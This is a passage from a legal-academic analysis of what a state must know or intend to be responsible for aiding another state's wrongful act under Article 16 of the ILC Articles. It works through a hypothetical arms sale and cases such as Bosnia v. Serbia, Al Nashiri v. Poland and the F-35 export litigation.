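Suppose a state sells artillery shells to a government fighting rebels. The buyer's artillery hit three hospitals last year, and independent investigators concluded that the gunners had aimed at them. An official in the seller's trade ministry approves another shipment, enough for three months of fighting. A few weeks later, the buyer fires some of these shells at a fourth hospital. The rule that protects hospitals binds both states, and the shells contributed significantly to the attack, so the seller's responsibility for helping depends only on the official's state of mind.

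When she signs the licence, she has to predict whether the buyer will attack another hospital and whether it will use these shells to do so. Milanovic criticises the Commission for treating these as a single question. For example, she might be certain the attacks will continue but expect the buyer to send these shells to a different front. Or she might know the buyer has no other shells but think it has probably stopped attacking hospitals.

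Both predictions concern decisions that the buyer has yet to make, so "knowledge" here can only mean foreseeing them with a high degree of probability. Whether the official can do that depends on how precisely she has to foresee the attack. She may be able to foresee that the buyer will hit at least one hospital, but she cannot know which one or on which day, because the buyer may not have chosen yet.

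As a rough estimate, if attacks come at random at last year's rate of three a year, the chance of at least one in the next three months is about 53 per cent. If the buyer had hit eighteen hospitals last year, it would be about 99 per cent. If the seller supplied only half of that buyer's shells, so that each attack had an even chance of involving them, the chance of at least one attack with the seller's shells would be about 89 per cent. Real wars are less regular, and a ceasefire or a new commander could make last year's rate useless as a guide. Still, three past attacks give her good reason to worry, though only a record closer to eighteen would make another attack nearly certain.

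This calculation only helps the claimant if knowing about a pattern is enough. Milanovic thinks it is, because even in criminal law an accomplice need only know the general type of offence, not its time and place. Moynihan reports that Crawford's later book cites a stricter view, that the helper must know of a wrongful act "with a high degree of particularity". If the helper had to know which hospital would be attacked, a state could hardly ever be responsible for selling ammunition, because buyers choose most of their targets after delivery. The requirement makes more sense if the helper must know what kind of violation it is helping. Knowing that the buyer has a bad human rights record would then be too vague, but knowing that its artillery targets hospitals would be enough.

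Another view, defended by the English lawyer Vaughan Lowe, is that states may normally presume that others will act lawfully. Because shells have lawful uses, this is a sensible starting point for a first sale to a government with a clean record. It is much less convincing for a sale to a government that has already attacked three hospitals, because those attacks are evidence that the presumption is false.

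### Facts or illegality

The official might know how the buyer will use the guns but not that this use is unlawful. Some lawyers think knowing the facts is enough. According to Moynihan, most think the helper must also know that the conduct is illegal. The Commission discussed this in 1999, when its member John Dugard argued that the helper must know of the act's "wrongfulness" as well as its circumstances. Crawford objected that ignorance of the law is no excuse.

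The disagreement matters less for hospitals than it seems to. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters use it to attack the enemy. If the official believed the buyer's claim that rebels had been firing mortars from the wards, she was mistaken about the facts. On either view, she did not know the circumstances that made the attack unlawful. If she thought an army may shell any hospital that treats wounded rebels, her mistake was purely about the law. Excusing her for it would give governments a reason not to train their licensing staff.

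Responsibility is harder to decide when the law itself is unclear. Nolte and Aust discuss the Ilisu dam, which Turkey planned to build on the Tigris, upstream of Syria and Iraq. Austria, Germany and Switzerland agreed to guarantee export credits for the project. Whether Turkey would break the law depended on vague duties to share the river fairly and consult its neighbours, and on disputed facts about what consultation had taken place. Nolte and Aust also discuss the 2003 invasion of Iraq. German troops guarded American bases during the war, and German warships escorted American ships on their way to the Gulf. Most lawyers rejected the American and British argument that the Security Council had authorised the invasion, but many took it seriously.

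In such cases, they argue, only the state that acts should bear the risk of being wrong. Otherwise governments would have to investigate their partners constantly and would abandon much useful cooperation. This is reasonable for a dam, where the helper may understand the law no better than anyone else. It is more troubling for a war, because a powerful state can usually find a lawyer to make an arguable case, and its allies could then help it without risk. Their approach would not help the ammunition seller much, since the rule against deliberately attacking a working hospital is among the clearest in international law.

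### Must the helper want the wrongful act to happen?

Lawyers who require purpose start from the commentary, which they say must be read together with the article. They argue that governments would probably not have accepted a wider rule, and they point to the many states that openly help partners with poor records. On this view, the official who approves the shell sale for the money is not responsible, even if she is sure that the buyer will fire the shells at a hospital.

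Nolte and Aust give the best-known defence of this position. Their example is a state that has regularly given development aid to a government that now uses some of it to suppress a minority. The donor may know this, but it does not give the money in order to suppress anyone. They think holding such donors responsible would discourage aid that does more good than harm.

The example is less persuasive once one asks when the donor learned of the suppression. If it learned only after paying, the knowledge requirement already protects it. If it learned beforehand and paid anyway, it needs a better defence than having had a different aim. It could perhaps argue that most of the money goes to clinics and that cutting it off would hurt the same minority. But that argument is about whether the benefits justify the harm, and a purpose requirement would also protect a donor that had no such justification.

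They recognize the difficulty and make an exception for manifest violations. A state that regularly exports military equipment to a government that is obviously using it to repress minorities should not escape responsibility by saying that it never wished to support the repression. In some cases, they write, enough knowledge can make up for a lack of intent. This exception brings them much closer to the lawyers who require only knowledge. If the buyer has shelled eighteen hospitals in a year and everyone knows it, both sides would probably hold the seller responsible. They would still disagree about a seller who learned of the attacks from a secret report, because the seller would know of the violations but they would not be manifest.

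Those in the opposing camp rely on the text of Article 16, which does not require purpose, and note that the Commission examines its articles more closely than its commentaries. Milanovic counts Miles Jackson and Vladyslav Lanovoy, who have each written a book on complicity, among those who think that knowledge is enough. Their basic argument is that it would be morally unacceptable for a state to sell weapons that it knows the buyer will use for war crimes, and then escape responsibility because it was only interested in the price.

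Defenders of a knowledge standard also rely on criminal law. The military tribunals at Nuremberg and the later United Nations tribunals convicted people who knew that their help would assist a crime, without requiring that they wanted it committed. It would be odd if the trade official could go to prison for approving the shells while the state that employed her was not responsible. This argument is weakened by disagreement within criminal law itself, since the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Defenders of purpose add that criminal law protects a few very important interests, whereas Article 16 applies to every obligation that two states share, including routine ones about tariffs. That is a fair objection to copying criminal law wholesale, but it hardly explains why the rule should be more lenient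 for states than for individuals when the obligation is to protect hospitals.

A knowledge test need not be broad. Jackson, as Moynihan quotes him, requires awareness "approaching practical certainty" of the wrongful act. A seller who thinks another hospital attack is slightly more likely than not would fall well short of that standard. The fear that a knowledge test would end ordinary military cooperation therefore seems exaggerated.

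### Near certainty as a form of intent

A third group tries to reconcile the article with its commentary. Moynihan asks whether knowledge and intent differ less than they seem to, and treats near certainty as a form of intent. Milanovic calls the choice between the two a false dilemma. If the commentary's "intended" includes indirect intent, the official who signs for the money while practically certain of another attack both knows of the attack and intends to facilitate it.

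He points out in support that the Commission never defined intent. Its members had trained in different legal systems, and each may have read the word as lawyers at home would. But the phrase "with a view to facilitating" is awkward for his approach because, as he admits, it most naturally means purpose. His reading therefore corrects the commentary more than it explains what the Commission had in mind. It is still the best reading available, because it gives some effect to both texts and makes the indifferent seller responsible without extending the rule to every seller who takes a risk.

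Milanovic also treats direct intent as a separate form of fault, so a helper who wants the wrongful act does not have to be nearly certain that it will happen. This matters if an official hates the rebels and approves the shipment hoping that the buyer will destroy their hospitals, but thinks this unlikely because the buyer has promised to stop. If Article 16 requires near certainty in every case, she is not responsible, although she is worse than the official who only wanted the money. Treating intent separately fits the commentary less well, however, since the Commission apparently wanted the helper to be aware of the circumstances in every case.

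Milanovic adds wilful blindness as another form of fault, but only if the state would have been acting with indirect intent had it not avoided the truth. In the ammunition case, suppose the seller's military attaché in the buyer's capital offers to send the official the buyer's list of targets. She suspects that it includes hospitals and tells him not to send it. If the list does name hospitals, reading it would have made her nearly certain that the buyer would attack one, so on Milanovic's test she is as responsible as if she had read it. If it names only barracks and bridges, she behaved just as badly but does not meet the test, because reading it would not have made her nearly certain of an attack on a hospital.

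This condition keeps wilful blindness from becoming a general duty to investigate. An official who never suspected anything was careless at most, and one who suspected something but had no means of checking was not avoiding the truth. But the condition also makes the claim harder to prove, because the victim has to show what the official would have found, and the list is in the seller's embassy or the buyer's headquarters. If the attaché never wrote anything down, a court would have to work out what warning the attaché would have given.

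### If it were enough that the helper should have known

Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues propose the least demanding test in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2020). Under their sixth principle, a state knowingly assists a wrongful act if it "knew or should have known" the circumstances, even if it did not intend to facilitate the act. In their example, a state shares intelligence about people in a foreign country with a government that has a record of unlawful drone killings there. They do not think the state that shared the intelligence can claim afterwards that it didn't know what the government would do.

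Their main reason is that a rule that depends on intent may be unworkable, because governments keep programmes such as prisoner transfers secret precisely so that nobody can find out what they intended. But this is a problem of proof, and a court can deal with it by inferring intent from the circumstances. Nolte and Aust observe that what makes a state responsible and how a claimant proves it are separate questions. The difficulty of proving what an official knew does not justify holding her responsible for something she did not know.

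The precedents that Nollkaemper and colleagues cite are also weaker than they seem. They quote the phrase that Albania "must have known" of the mines from the Corfu Channel case and describe it as an element of constructive knowledge, but the Court had inferred that Albania actually knew. They also cite a dispute about the Chixoy dam in Guatemala, in which the petitioners argued that the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank should have known that the project would violate local people's rights. The court's judgment, however, held Guatemala responsible for its own acts. Human rights cases about prisoner transfers give them better support, but those cases concern special duties towards particular people. Nollkaemper and colleagues deliberately don't separate existing law from proposals for its development, and since the Commission did not take up the same proposal from the Netherlands,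 this principle is probably better understood as a proposal.

The proposal has some merit. A ministry that approves arms exports can reasonably be expected to read public reports about its customers, and under the other tests a state may be less likely to be held responsible if its officials never read them. But the proposal would extend Article 16, which concerns taking part in another state's wrong, to mere negligence. The group seems to have noticed that its test was wide. It kept the requirement of a shared obligation partly because dropping that too would have extended responsibility too far.

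The table shows how the positions differ when the same shells hit the same hospital and only the official's state of mind changes.

| What the official thought when she signed | Purpose required | Knowledge suffices | Milanovic | Nollkaemper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wanted hospitals hit and was nearly certain they would be | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
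| She wanted hospitals hit but thought it unlikely | Doubtful | Not responsible | Responsible | Depends on what she should have known |
| She wanted only the money but was nearly certain | Not responsible | Responsible | Responsible | Responsible |
| She suspected an attack and refused a list that would have made her nearly certain | Not responsible | Disputed | Responsible | Responsible |
| She saw a real chance of an attack and signed anyway | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible | Probably responsible |
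| She never thought about it, although the reports were public | Not responsible | Not responsible | Not responsible | Probably responsible |

The fifth row is probably the most common in practice. Many governments sell weapons knowing there is a real chance that the buyer will shell hospitals, but few want that to happen and few can be nearly certain that it will. Article 16 does not cover these governments on any of the first three views, which is a serious gap if Article 16 is meant to be the main legal control on the arms trade.

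Article 16 was not meant to be the only control, and more specific rules often require less knowledge. Under the Convention against Torture, a state may not send a person to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing he would be in danger of torture, so it cannot defend itself by saying that torture was not certain. Milanovic argues that the laws of war and human rights law also contain their own complicity rules, which cover some serious violations when the helper was aware only of a risk. Nolte and Aust infer from such rules that Article 16 should stay narrow, since states have agreed to stricter duties where they wanted them. One could equally infer that states can accept a lower threshold. The special rules at least weaken the argument that a narrow Article 16 would leave victims with nothing.

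### Serious breaches that everyone knows about

The ILC Articles contain a stricter rule for serious breaches of peremptory norms, the few rules that states cannot set aside even by agreement, such as the prohibitions of genocide and aggression. Under Article 41(2), no state may give aid or assistance in maintaining a situation created by such a breach. The article does not mention knowledge or intent. The Commission explained in its commentary that it saw no need to, because it is "hardly conceivable" that a state would not have noticed another state committing a serious breach.

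Article 41(2) applies after the breach, whereas Article 16 covers help in committing it. If the buyer had invaded and annexed a neighbouring province, shells that helped its army hold the province could fall under Article 41(2). Shells for the next attack on a hospital would usually fall under Article 16, even if attacking hospitals was a serious breach, because the seller would be contributing to a new wrong rather than preserving the results of an old one. The stricter rule is therefore of limited help in the ammunition case.

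Nolte and Aust use Article 41(2) to support their narrow reading of Article 16. They argue that if the Commission left the mental element out of Article 41(2) because serious breaches are obvious, it must have thought that uncertainty about the wrongful act matters in ordinary cases. That is right, but it supports a requirement of knowledge better than one of purpose, because a breach's notoriety shows that the helper knew about it but not what the helper wanted. Milanovic similarly points out that the Commission's explanation refers only to what a state would notice, as if the mental element in Article 16 had been knowledge all along.

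He also doubts that notoriety can replace proof of knowledge. A government may conceal even a very serious breach, such as abuse in prisons closed to outsiders. A helper may also know about the breach without realising that its aid is prolonging the results. For example, a state that pays for a power station may know that the recipient has annexed a province, but not that the recipient plans to supply the electricity to its garrisons there. Milanovic accepts that a court could infer or even presume knowledge more readily when the breach is serious, but thinks it would be excessive to drop the fault requirement entirely. A presumption would fit the Commission's reasoning better than a rule without a mental element. Because the annexation is public, the donor could hardly deny knowing about it, but it could still try to show that it did not know the electricity would go to the garrisons.

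## How courts have decided whether a helping state knew

Courts have seldom had to decide whether a government knew enough to be responsible for helping someone else break the law. The leading ruling is still from the International Court of Justice (2007), in Bosnia's case against Serbia. The Court held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but had not been complicit in it, and it reached both results on the same evidence.

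### One set of facts, two results

The judges had little doubt that the killers at Srebrenica had used resources from Belgrade, then the capital of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. *Declaration of Judge Keith* (Keith, 2007) lists some of this support. Belgrade provided the Bosnian Serb army with 1,800 officers, whom it continued to house and promote, and gave large sums to Republika Srpska, the state the Bosnian Serbs had proclaimed. In 1994 Republika Srpska's president, Radovan Karadžić, told his assembly that "without Serbia nothing would have happened".

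Bosnia therefore had ample proof of aid, and its complicity claim depended on what Belgrade had known. Article 16 did not apply directly, because it covers help to another state and Republika Srpska was not one. The Court still used it as a guide, because it saw no difference of substance between aid under that article and complicity under the Genocide Convention. The Court left open whether an accomplice must share the killers' intent to destroy the group, but held that an accomplice must at least be aware of that intent. It found that Bosnia had not proved Belgrade was aware of it.

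To be complicit, Belgrade had to know both that a massacre was imminent or under way and that the Bosnian Serb commanders meant to destroy a protected group, at least in part. In the 1949 case, Albania had only to know that there were mines in its waters. The commanders decided to kill the men of Srebrenica only shortly before they began, and their troops did most of the killing between 13 and 16 July 1995. The Court found no conclusive proof that anyone had told Belgrade of the decision at the time. Years of earlier support did not make Belgrade complicit, because only help that a state gives after becoming aware of the genocide counts. The Court rejected the complicity claim by eleven votes to four.

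Bosnia's other claim, that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, succeeded by twelve votes to three. A state can breach this duty by doing nothing. The duty arises as soon as the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, but the state breaches it only if genocide then takes place. The state must use the means reasonably available to it, which depend largely on its influence over the people involved. It cannot excuse inaction by showing that its efforts would have failed, partly because several states acting together might have succeeded.

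Belgrade had more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other government did, and in 1993 the Court had ordered it to make sure that forces under its influence did not commit genocide. The judgment gives two conversations as evidence that Belgrade knew of the risk. On 14 July, the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milošević, that he was seriously concerned and pressed him to arrange access for the Red Cross and the United Nations refugee agency. Later, during peace negotiations, the American general Wesley Clark asked Milošević how he could have let Ratko Mladić, the Bosnian Serb commander, kill all those people. According to Clark, Milošević said he had warned Mladić not to do it, but Mladić had not listened. Milošević denied having said this.

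The two claims came out differently mainly because one required the leaders in Belgrade to know of a risk and the other required them to know of the genocide itself. The distinction between actual and constructive knowledge mattered less. The duty to prevent does extend to a risk that a state should have noticed, but the Court hardly needed that extension because it inferred actual knowledge from the evidence. It found that the Yugoslav authorities "could hardly have been unaware" of the serious risk, and that Milošević's warning to Mladić showed that the dangers were known.

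The Court used Clark's testimony rather selectively. It treated Milošević's warning to Mladić as evidence that Milošević saw the danger, but then found that Belgrade "did nothing" to prevent the massacres, even though a warning would have been an attempt to prevent them. The Court could have better justified the same result by saying that one ignored warning was far too little from a government that kept Mladić's army supplied.

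Only eight of the fifteen judges voted for both results. Four thought Serbia had also been complicit, and three thought it was responsible for neither complicity nor failure to prevent.

Bosnia received no compensation because the Court found it had not proved that Belgrade could have stopped the genocide. Bosnia did not need that proof to establish the breach. The Court treated its declaration of the breach as a sufficient remedy. It also said that it was interpreting only the Genocide Convention, and was not setting a threshold for every treaty that contains a duty to prevent something.

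### The judges who thought that Belgrade knew

Keith agreed with the majority that an accomplice must know of the killers' intent, and he thought this knowledge was enough. He borrowed another judge's example of a merchant who sells poison gas knowing that the buyer will use it to destroy a people. The merchant is an accomplice even if he cares only about the sale. Keith disagreed with the majority on the facts, because he thought Bosnia had proved that Belgrade knew.

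His argument depends on what happened during the killing. The Bosnian Serb command changed its plans on 12 or 13 July, and the mass executions began on the 14th. That day, Bildt was negotiating with Milošević near Belgrade when Mladić joined them. Milošević said he did not control the matter, but after he intervened, they reached an agreement in principle. Mladić returned the next day to settle the details with the commander of the United Nations force. Keith concluded that Milošević "must have known" of the change of plan, and therefore of the intent behind it. He based this on Milošević's role in the war, his relationship with Mladić and his part in these talks. He considered actual knowledge proved to the high standard the majority had set.

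This is a strong circumstantial case, but Mladić was using the talks to deceive Bildt. He promised the Red Cross immediate access to prisoners while his troops were executing them, and he could have deceived Milošević too. The international officials who met both men on 15 July had heard reports of grave abuses but did not know that systematic executions had begun, so attending the meetings was not enough to learn of them. If Milošević first learned of the executions on 14 or 15 July, Belgrade had only two or three days left to give help that would count as complicity. Keith relies on the continuing flow of support, but does not identify anything that Belgrade supplied in those days.

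Al-Khasawneh (2007), in *Application of Genocide Convention (Diss. Op. Al-Khasawneh)*, conceded that each fact might prove little alone. He listed Mladić's decisive role, his closeness to Milošević, the negotiations and the remark to Clark, and thought that together they clearly established that Belgrade was fully aware of what was being decided. The Court had reasoned the same way in 1949, when it gave special weight to linked facts that lead to one conclusion and did not ask for proof that any lookout's report had reached the government in Tirana. In 2007, the majority instead looked for proof that somebody had brought the decision to Belgrade's attention.

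Each force's relationship to the state explains this difference better than the gravity of the charge does, because the Court had also required proof beyond reasonable doubt against Albania. Albania's lookouts had orders to report every movement in the channel, whereas the Court had found that Mladić's army was not acting on Belgrade's instructions at Srebrenica. Lookouts normally tell their own commander what they see, but an allied general may have reasons to withhold information from the state that supports him.

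Bennouna (2007), in *Declaration of Judge Bennouna*, pointed to Yugoslav officers at the headquarters of the Bosnian Serb army and thought it inconceivable that they had not informed their superiors. He also said that the Scorpions, a paramilitary unit with ties to the Serbian interior ministry, had taken part in the massacre. These facts resemble the evidence about the Albanian lookouts more closely than the talks with Bildt do.

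Bennouna is less clear about what they prove. He accepts "actual or constructive knowledge" for complicity, then writes that Belgrade should have known of the preparations, and concludes that it had full knowledge. If the officers never passed on what they learned, the leaders in Belgrade might still have been at fault for not knowing, but they would not have had full knowledge.

Mahiou (2007), in *Application of Genocide Convention (Diss. Op. Mahiou)*, went further than the other three. He thought Yugoslavia was itself one of the perpetrators and so strictly could not also be an accomplice, but he considered the evidence sufficient for complicity if the Court rejected that view. In discussing Belgrade's control of the Bosnian Serbs, he cited an indictment of the Yugoslav chief of staff, which alleged that the general staff received intelligence reports from the Bosnian Serb army. Such reports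 would have been good evidence of knowledge, but an indictment contains only accusations.

### The secret prison in Poland

The European Court of Human Rights could more easily decide what Poland had known about a secret American prison, because Polish officials had helped to run the flights. According to Open Society Justice Initiative's *Al-Nashiri v. Poland*, an account from the applicant's side, the CIA held Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, a Saudi national, in Afghanistan and Thailand before flying him to Poland in early December 2002. Its interrogators subjected him to mock executions there. Another prisoner, Abu Zubaydah, arrived on the same plane, according to a case summary by the legal database Lexploria. The court ruled for both men on 24 July 2014 in *Case of Al Nashiri v. Poland* and *Husayn (Abu Zubaydah) v. Poland*.

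Some of the evidence concerned the flights. The operators filed false flight plans that named other destinations, but Polish air traffic controllers guided the planes to Szymany, a small airport in the north of the country. Border guard records, which the Polish human rights foundation HFHR made public in 2010, list seven Gulfstream jets that brought 20 people to Szymany between December 2002 and September 2003.

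More evidence came from the airport, where the authorities had a special procedure for these planes. They secured the area and kept ordinary staff away, and vehicles from a nearby Polish intelligence base, where the CIA held its prisoners, met the planes on the runway. The court also considered that newspapers, human rights organisations and international bodies had been publicly reporting since early 2002 that American forces abused people they suspected of terrorism.

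Poland withheld documents that the court had requested. As in El-Masri's case two years earlier, the judges drew inferences from this lack of cooperation and required proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The evidence resembles the two series of facts in the Corfu Channel case, Albania's behaviour and the view from its coast. The controllers and border guards correspond to the Albanian lookouts but are much better evidence, because a lookout could have been asleep or looking the other way, whereas the controllers had to deal with the planes to land them. The false flight plans correspond to Albania's silence about the minefield. They are also better evidence, because the concealment happened during the operation rather than weeks later, and anyone who helps disguise a flight knows there is something to hide.

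The flight plans alone could show that Poland knew there was something to hide, but not that it knew what. Poland could have claimed to believe that it was helping an ally conceal the movements of spies or equipment. The guarded base, the vehicles on the runway and the repeated landings make that explanation harder to accept. The court concluded that Poland had known the nature and purpose of what the CIA was doing on its territory.

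The court held that Poland ought to have known that people in the CIA's hands faced a serious risk of ill-treatment, because Poland knew what the prison was for and the reports of abuse were public. It did not conclude that Poland had known of the torture, and thought it unlikely that Polish officials had witnessed the interrogations or known exactly what happened in them. The judgment therefore combines inferred actual knowledge of the operation with constructive knowledge of the danger.

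This combination was enough because Poland had its own duties to the prisoners. The European Convention on Human Rights obliges a state to protect people on its territory from torture by anyone, so the court did not need to apply Article 16 to hold Poland responsible for allowing the CIA to operate there. Under that article, a finding that Poland ought to have seen a serious risk would probably not have been enough. In 2018 the court reached similar conclusions about CIA prisons in Lithuania and Romania.

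### Weapons for a war in progress

Claimants in arms export cases usually want a court to stop the next delivery. The judges therefore have to consider what the buyer might do, and can often avoid deciding what an official knew about past deliveries.

On 1 March 2024, Nicaragua sued Germany at the International Court of Justice over German support for Israel during the war in Gaza, according to the Court's *Summary of the Order of 30 April 2024* (2024). Nicaragua argued that Germany, one of Israel's largest suppliers of weapons, was facilitating genocide and violations of the laws of war, and asked for emergency measures. ICTJ's *ICJ Rejects Emergency Measures Over German Arms Exports to Israel* (2024) reports that the Court refused by fifteen votes to one. The dissenter was Al-Khasawneh, the judge Nicaragua had chosen for the case.

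The Court relied on Germany's account of its exports. The value of new licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024, and officials had to assess each application for the risk of violations. Since the start of the war, Germany had approved only four licences for what its law calls war weapons, two of them for training ammunition. The Court found that the circumstances did not require an emergency order, but it did not decide whether Germany had done anything wrong or what Germany knew.

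The Court did remind Germany of its obligations. It repeated the 2007 formula on preventing genocide and added that states transferring arms to a party to a conflict must avoid the risk that the arms will be used to violate the Genocide Convention or the Geneva Conventions. If the Court applies that language on the merits, Nicaragua will not have to show that Germany was nearly certain the arms would be used that way.

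Before the Court can rule on what Germany knew, Nicaragua has to overcome Germany's objection that the Court cannot judge its conduct without judging Israel, which is not a party. The Court declined to dismiss the case at that stage but left the objection open. In July 2024, it gave Nicaragua a year to file its written case and Germany another year to answer, which made a judgment unlikely before 2027.

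Campaigners in Britain and the Netherlands challenged the export of parts for F-35 fighter jets. In September 2024, the British government suspended 30 export licences for Israel. *Challenge to export of military parts that might be used by Israel* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) explains that the government had decided Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war in Gaza, and saw a clear risk that Israel might use British equipment to commit or facilitate serious violations. But the government exempted F-35 parts that went into an international pool of spares.

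Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, asked the High Court to review this exemption. It did not need to prove a clear risk, because the government had already found one. The government argued that withdrawing from the F-35 programme would harm national security and undermine American confidence in Britain. The High Court refused to let the case proceed in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025). According to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*, the judges accepted that Israel could use the parts to break the law, but held that such a sensitive political question was for the executive to decide. The Court of Appeal (2025) refused permission to appeal that November.

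The judges decided only who should determine whether Britain broke international law, so that question remains open. The government's own finding could still matter in another court, because Britain announced a clear risk in September 2024 and could hardly claim afterwards that it had not noticed one. But Article 16 would require considerably more than awareness of a clear risk.

A Dutch appeal court went further. In February 2024, the court in The Hague ordered the government to stop supplying F-35 parts to Israel, according to Opinio Juris' *Dutch Supreme Court Orders Executive Branch to Reassess Export of F-35 Parts* (2025). It had assessed the evidence itself and found a clear risk of serious violations. On 3 October 2025, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) overturned the order and gave the minister six weeks to reassess the licence by the same test. Daily Sabah's *Dutch government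 ordered to review F-35 parts export license to Israel* reports that the Supreme Court held the appeal court had not been entitled to make its own assessment.

The Supreme Court read the treaties narrowly on whether a government must reassess an existing arms export licence when circumstances change. According to an academic commentary, *De Hoge Raad over de F-35-uitvoer naar Israël*, it held that neither the Arms Trade Treaty nor the European Union's common rules on arms exports require this, but that a government that chooses to reassess a licence must apply the international criteria. This gives a cautious ministry a reason not to review an open-ended licence granted in peacetime when war breaks out, because it could leave the licence alone but would have to act on what a review found. The Dutch government had already begun a review, so it could not rely on the absence of a duty to reassess.

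The government also argued that a ban would achieve nothing, because the United States would deliver the parts anyway. The International Court of Justice had rejected a similar excuse in Bosnia's case. The argument is also irrelevant under a test of clear risk, which concerns what the buyer might do with the parts, not whether it could get them elsewhere. PAX, one of the organisations that brought the case, reports in *Crucial victory* that the Netherlands now recognises a continuing clear risk and has kept deliveries suspended. The claimants therefore got much of what they wanted from the minister, even though they had lost their court order.

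The Arms Trade Treaty also has a rule that requires knowledge. Article 6 prohibits a transfer if the state knows, when authorising it, that the buyer would use the weapons for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Neither the British nor the Dutch ruling established that a government had such knowledge. Governments and courts have so far agreed much more readily that there is a clear risk.

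### Drone strikes through Ramstein

The American air base at Ramstein, in south-western Germany, relays signals between drone pilots in the United States and aircraft over Yemen. In 2012, an American drone strike in Yemen killed relatives of several men, who later asked the German courts to make the German government prevent the base from being used for such strikes. Germany knew the signals passed through Ramstein. The courts had to decide whether the strikes were unlawful often enough, and whether Germany was closely enough connected to them, to oblige it to intervene.

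German courts disagreed for a decade. GPIL's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021) describes the earlier rulings. A court in Cologne rejected the claim, partly because it thought the government could reasonably assume that the United States was supporting Yemen in an armed conflict, with Yemen's agreement. In 2019, a higher court in Münster ordered the government to take appropriate measures to ensure that the United States used the base lawfully. The Federal Administrative Court reversed that order in 2020.

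On 15 July 2025, the Federal Constitutional Court rejected the men's complaint. It applied the German constitution's protection of life rather than Article 16, and accepted that the state can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad. DW's *US drone war* (2025) reported that Berlin was "not absolved of all responsibility". But the duty requires a sufficient connection with German state authority and a serious risk of systematic violations of the applicable international law. According to osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge*, the court relied on the lower courts' findings that there was no such risk. It therefore left open whether Germany was responsible for what happened through the base.

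The word "systematic" makes this test hard to meet. The men had to show a pattern that would probably continue, so proving that the 2012 strike was unlawful would not have been enough. The United States holds most of the evidence about whom it targeted and why, and Germany may not have seen much of it. Lawyers also disagree about whom a state may target in such a conflict, so an ally can know exactly what happened in each strike and still argue that there is no pattern of violations.

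In the cases about weapons and bases, no court decided whether the supplier had the knowledge that Article 16 requires. The table lists the test that each court applied or, if it did not rule on the merits, the test at issue.

| Case | Rule | Threshold | Main evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia v. Serbia (2007), complicity | Genocide Convention, with Article 16 as a guide | Awareness of the genocide and of the killers' specific intent | Continuing support for the Bosnian Serbs; no proof that Belgrade learned of the decision to kill | Not complicit, 11–4 |
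| Bosnia v. Serbia (2007), prevention | Genocide Convention, duty to prevent | Aware, or should normally have been aware, of a serious danger | Bildt's visit, Clark's testimony, Belgrade's influence | Responsible, 12–3; no compensation |
| Al Nashiri v. Poland (2014) | European Convention on Human Rights | Knew, or ought to have known, of a serious risk of ill-treatment | False flight plans, airport procedures, public reports, withheld documents | Responsible |
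| Nicaragua v. Germany (2024 order) | Genocide Convention and Geneva Conventions | Not decided; the Court recalled duties that depend on risk | Falling value of licences, case-by-case assessment | Emergency measures refused, 15–1; merits undecided |
| Al-Haq, United Kingdom (2025) | British export criteria | Clear risk of serious violations | The government's own assessment | Left to the executive |
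| F-35 parts, Netherlands (2025) | Arms Trade Treaty and European Union rules | Clear risk of serious violations | Not assessed by the Supreme Court | Minister had to reassess; exports still suspended |
| Ramstein, Germany (2025) | Right to life in the German constitution | Serious risk of systematic violations | Lower courts' findings on American practice | Complaint rejected; Germany's connection left open |

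## Which officials' knowledge counts as the state's

When a court finds that Belgrade or Poland knew something, it is making a finding about particular officials, and the result can depend on which officials count. In the *Corfu Channel Case*, the experts reported on what "these coastguards" must have noticed, but the International Court of Justice reached a conclusion about what "the Albanian Government" knew. The judgment does not explain why the government knew what a sentry on a hill above Saranda saw.

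### From the lookouts to the government

Both sides' wording bears on this gap. Britain alleged that "the Albanian Government or its agents" were well aware of the mines, which would have covered a case where only the coastal authorities knew. Albania's counsel said Albania had been "informed" of the operation, which suggests that a report had to reach somebody. The Court attributed the knowledge to the government but placed the duty to warn the squadron on the "coastal authorities".

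There are three ways to justify the Court's conclusion. The simplest is to treat any organ's knowledge as the state's. The sentries were soldiers, so Albania knew whatever they knew.

A narrower justification covers only officials who could have done something about the mines. The commander of the coastal defences is the obvious candidate. According to Krylov, he had a battery near Saranda and three coastguard posts under him. He had ordered gunfire towards foreign warships in May 1946, so he could presumably also have had such ships warned. His knowledge of the mines would then count as the state's, whether or not anyone in Tirana knew of them.

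The remaining possibility is that the Court inferred the sentries' reports went up the chain of command. The sentries had orders to report every movement, and the experts found a telephone at the monastery in 1949. The documents Albania filed also suggest that news from the coast travelled quickly. They include a regimental commander's report dated 15 May 1946, the day of the gunfire, and a letter to Tirana dated the next day.

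This explanation fits the judgment best, because the Court would otherwise have had little reason to quote the order about reporting. But the order only required the posts to report to the commander, so it does not show what he told Tirana. The reports could also be wrong. On 22 October, the monastery post reported that the British ships were manoeuvring in combat formation, when they were sailing in single file. Sentries who misread four warships in daylight might have reported unknown ships at night without realising that the ships were laying mines. The commander would then have known about the ships but not the mines.

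### What the ILC Articles settle and leave open

The eight articles on attribution listed in Crawford's *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* all concern conduct. They cover, among others, state organs, groups that a state directs or controls, and officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Under the ILC Articles, a coastguard's failure to raise the alarm is therefore Albania's failure, however junior he is, but there is no separate rule on whether his knowledge is also Albania's.

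One could fill this gap by reading "conduct" to include the state of mind behind it. According to *‘Where is my mind?’*, the International Court of Justice has done this for genocidal intent. If a person whose acts count as the state's kills with that intent, the state has it too. The article presents this reading as plausible but not required. The Commission apparently chose "conduct" because it covers omissions as well as acts, and the rules also apply to legal entities, which have no minds.

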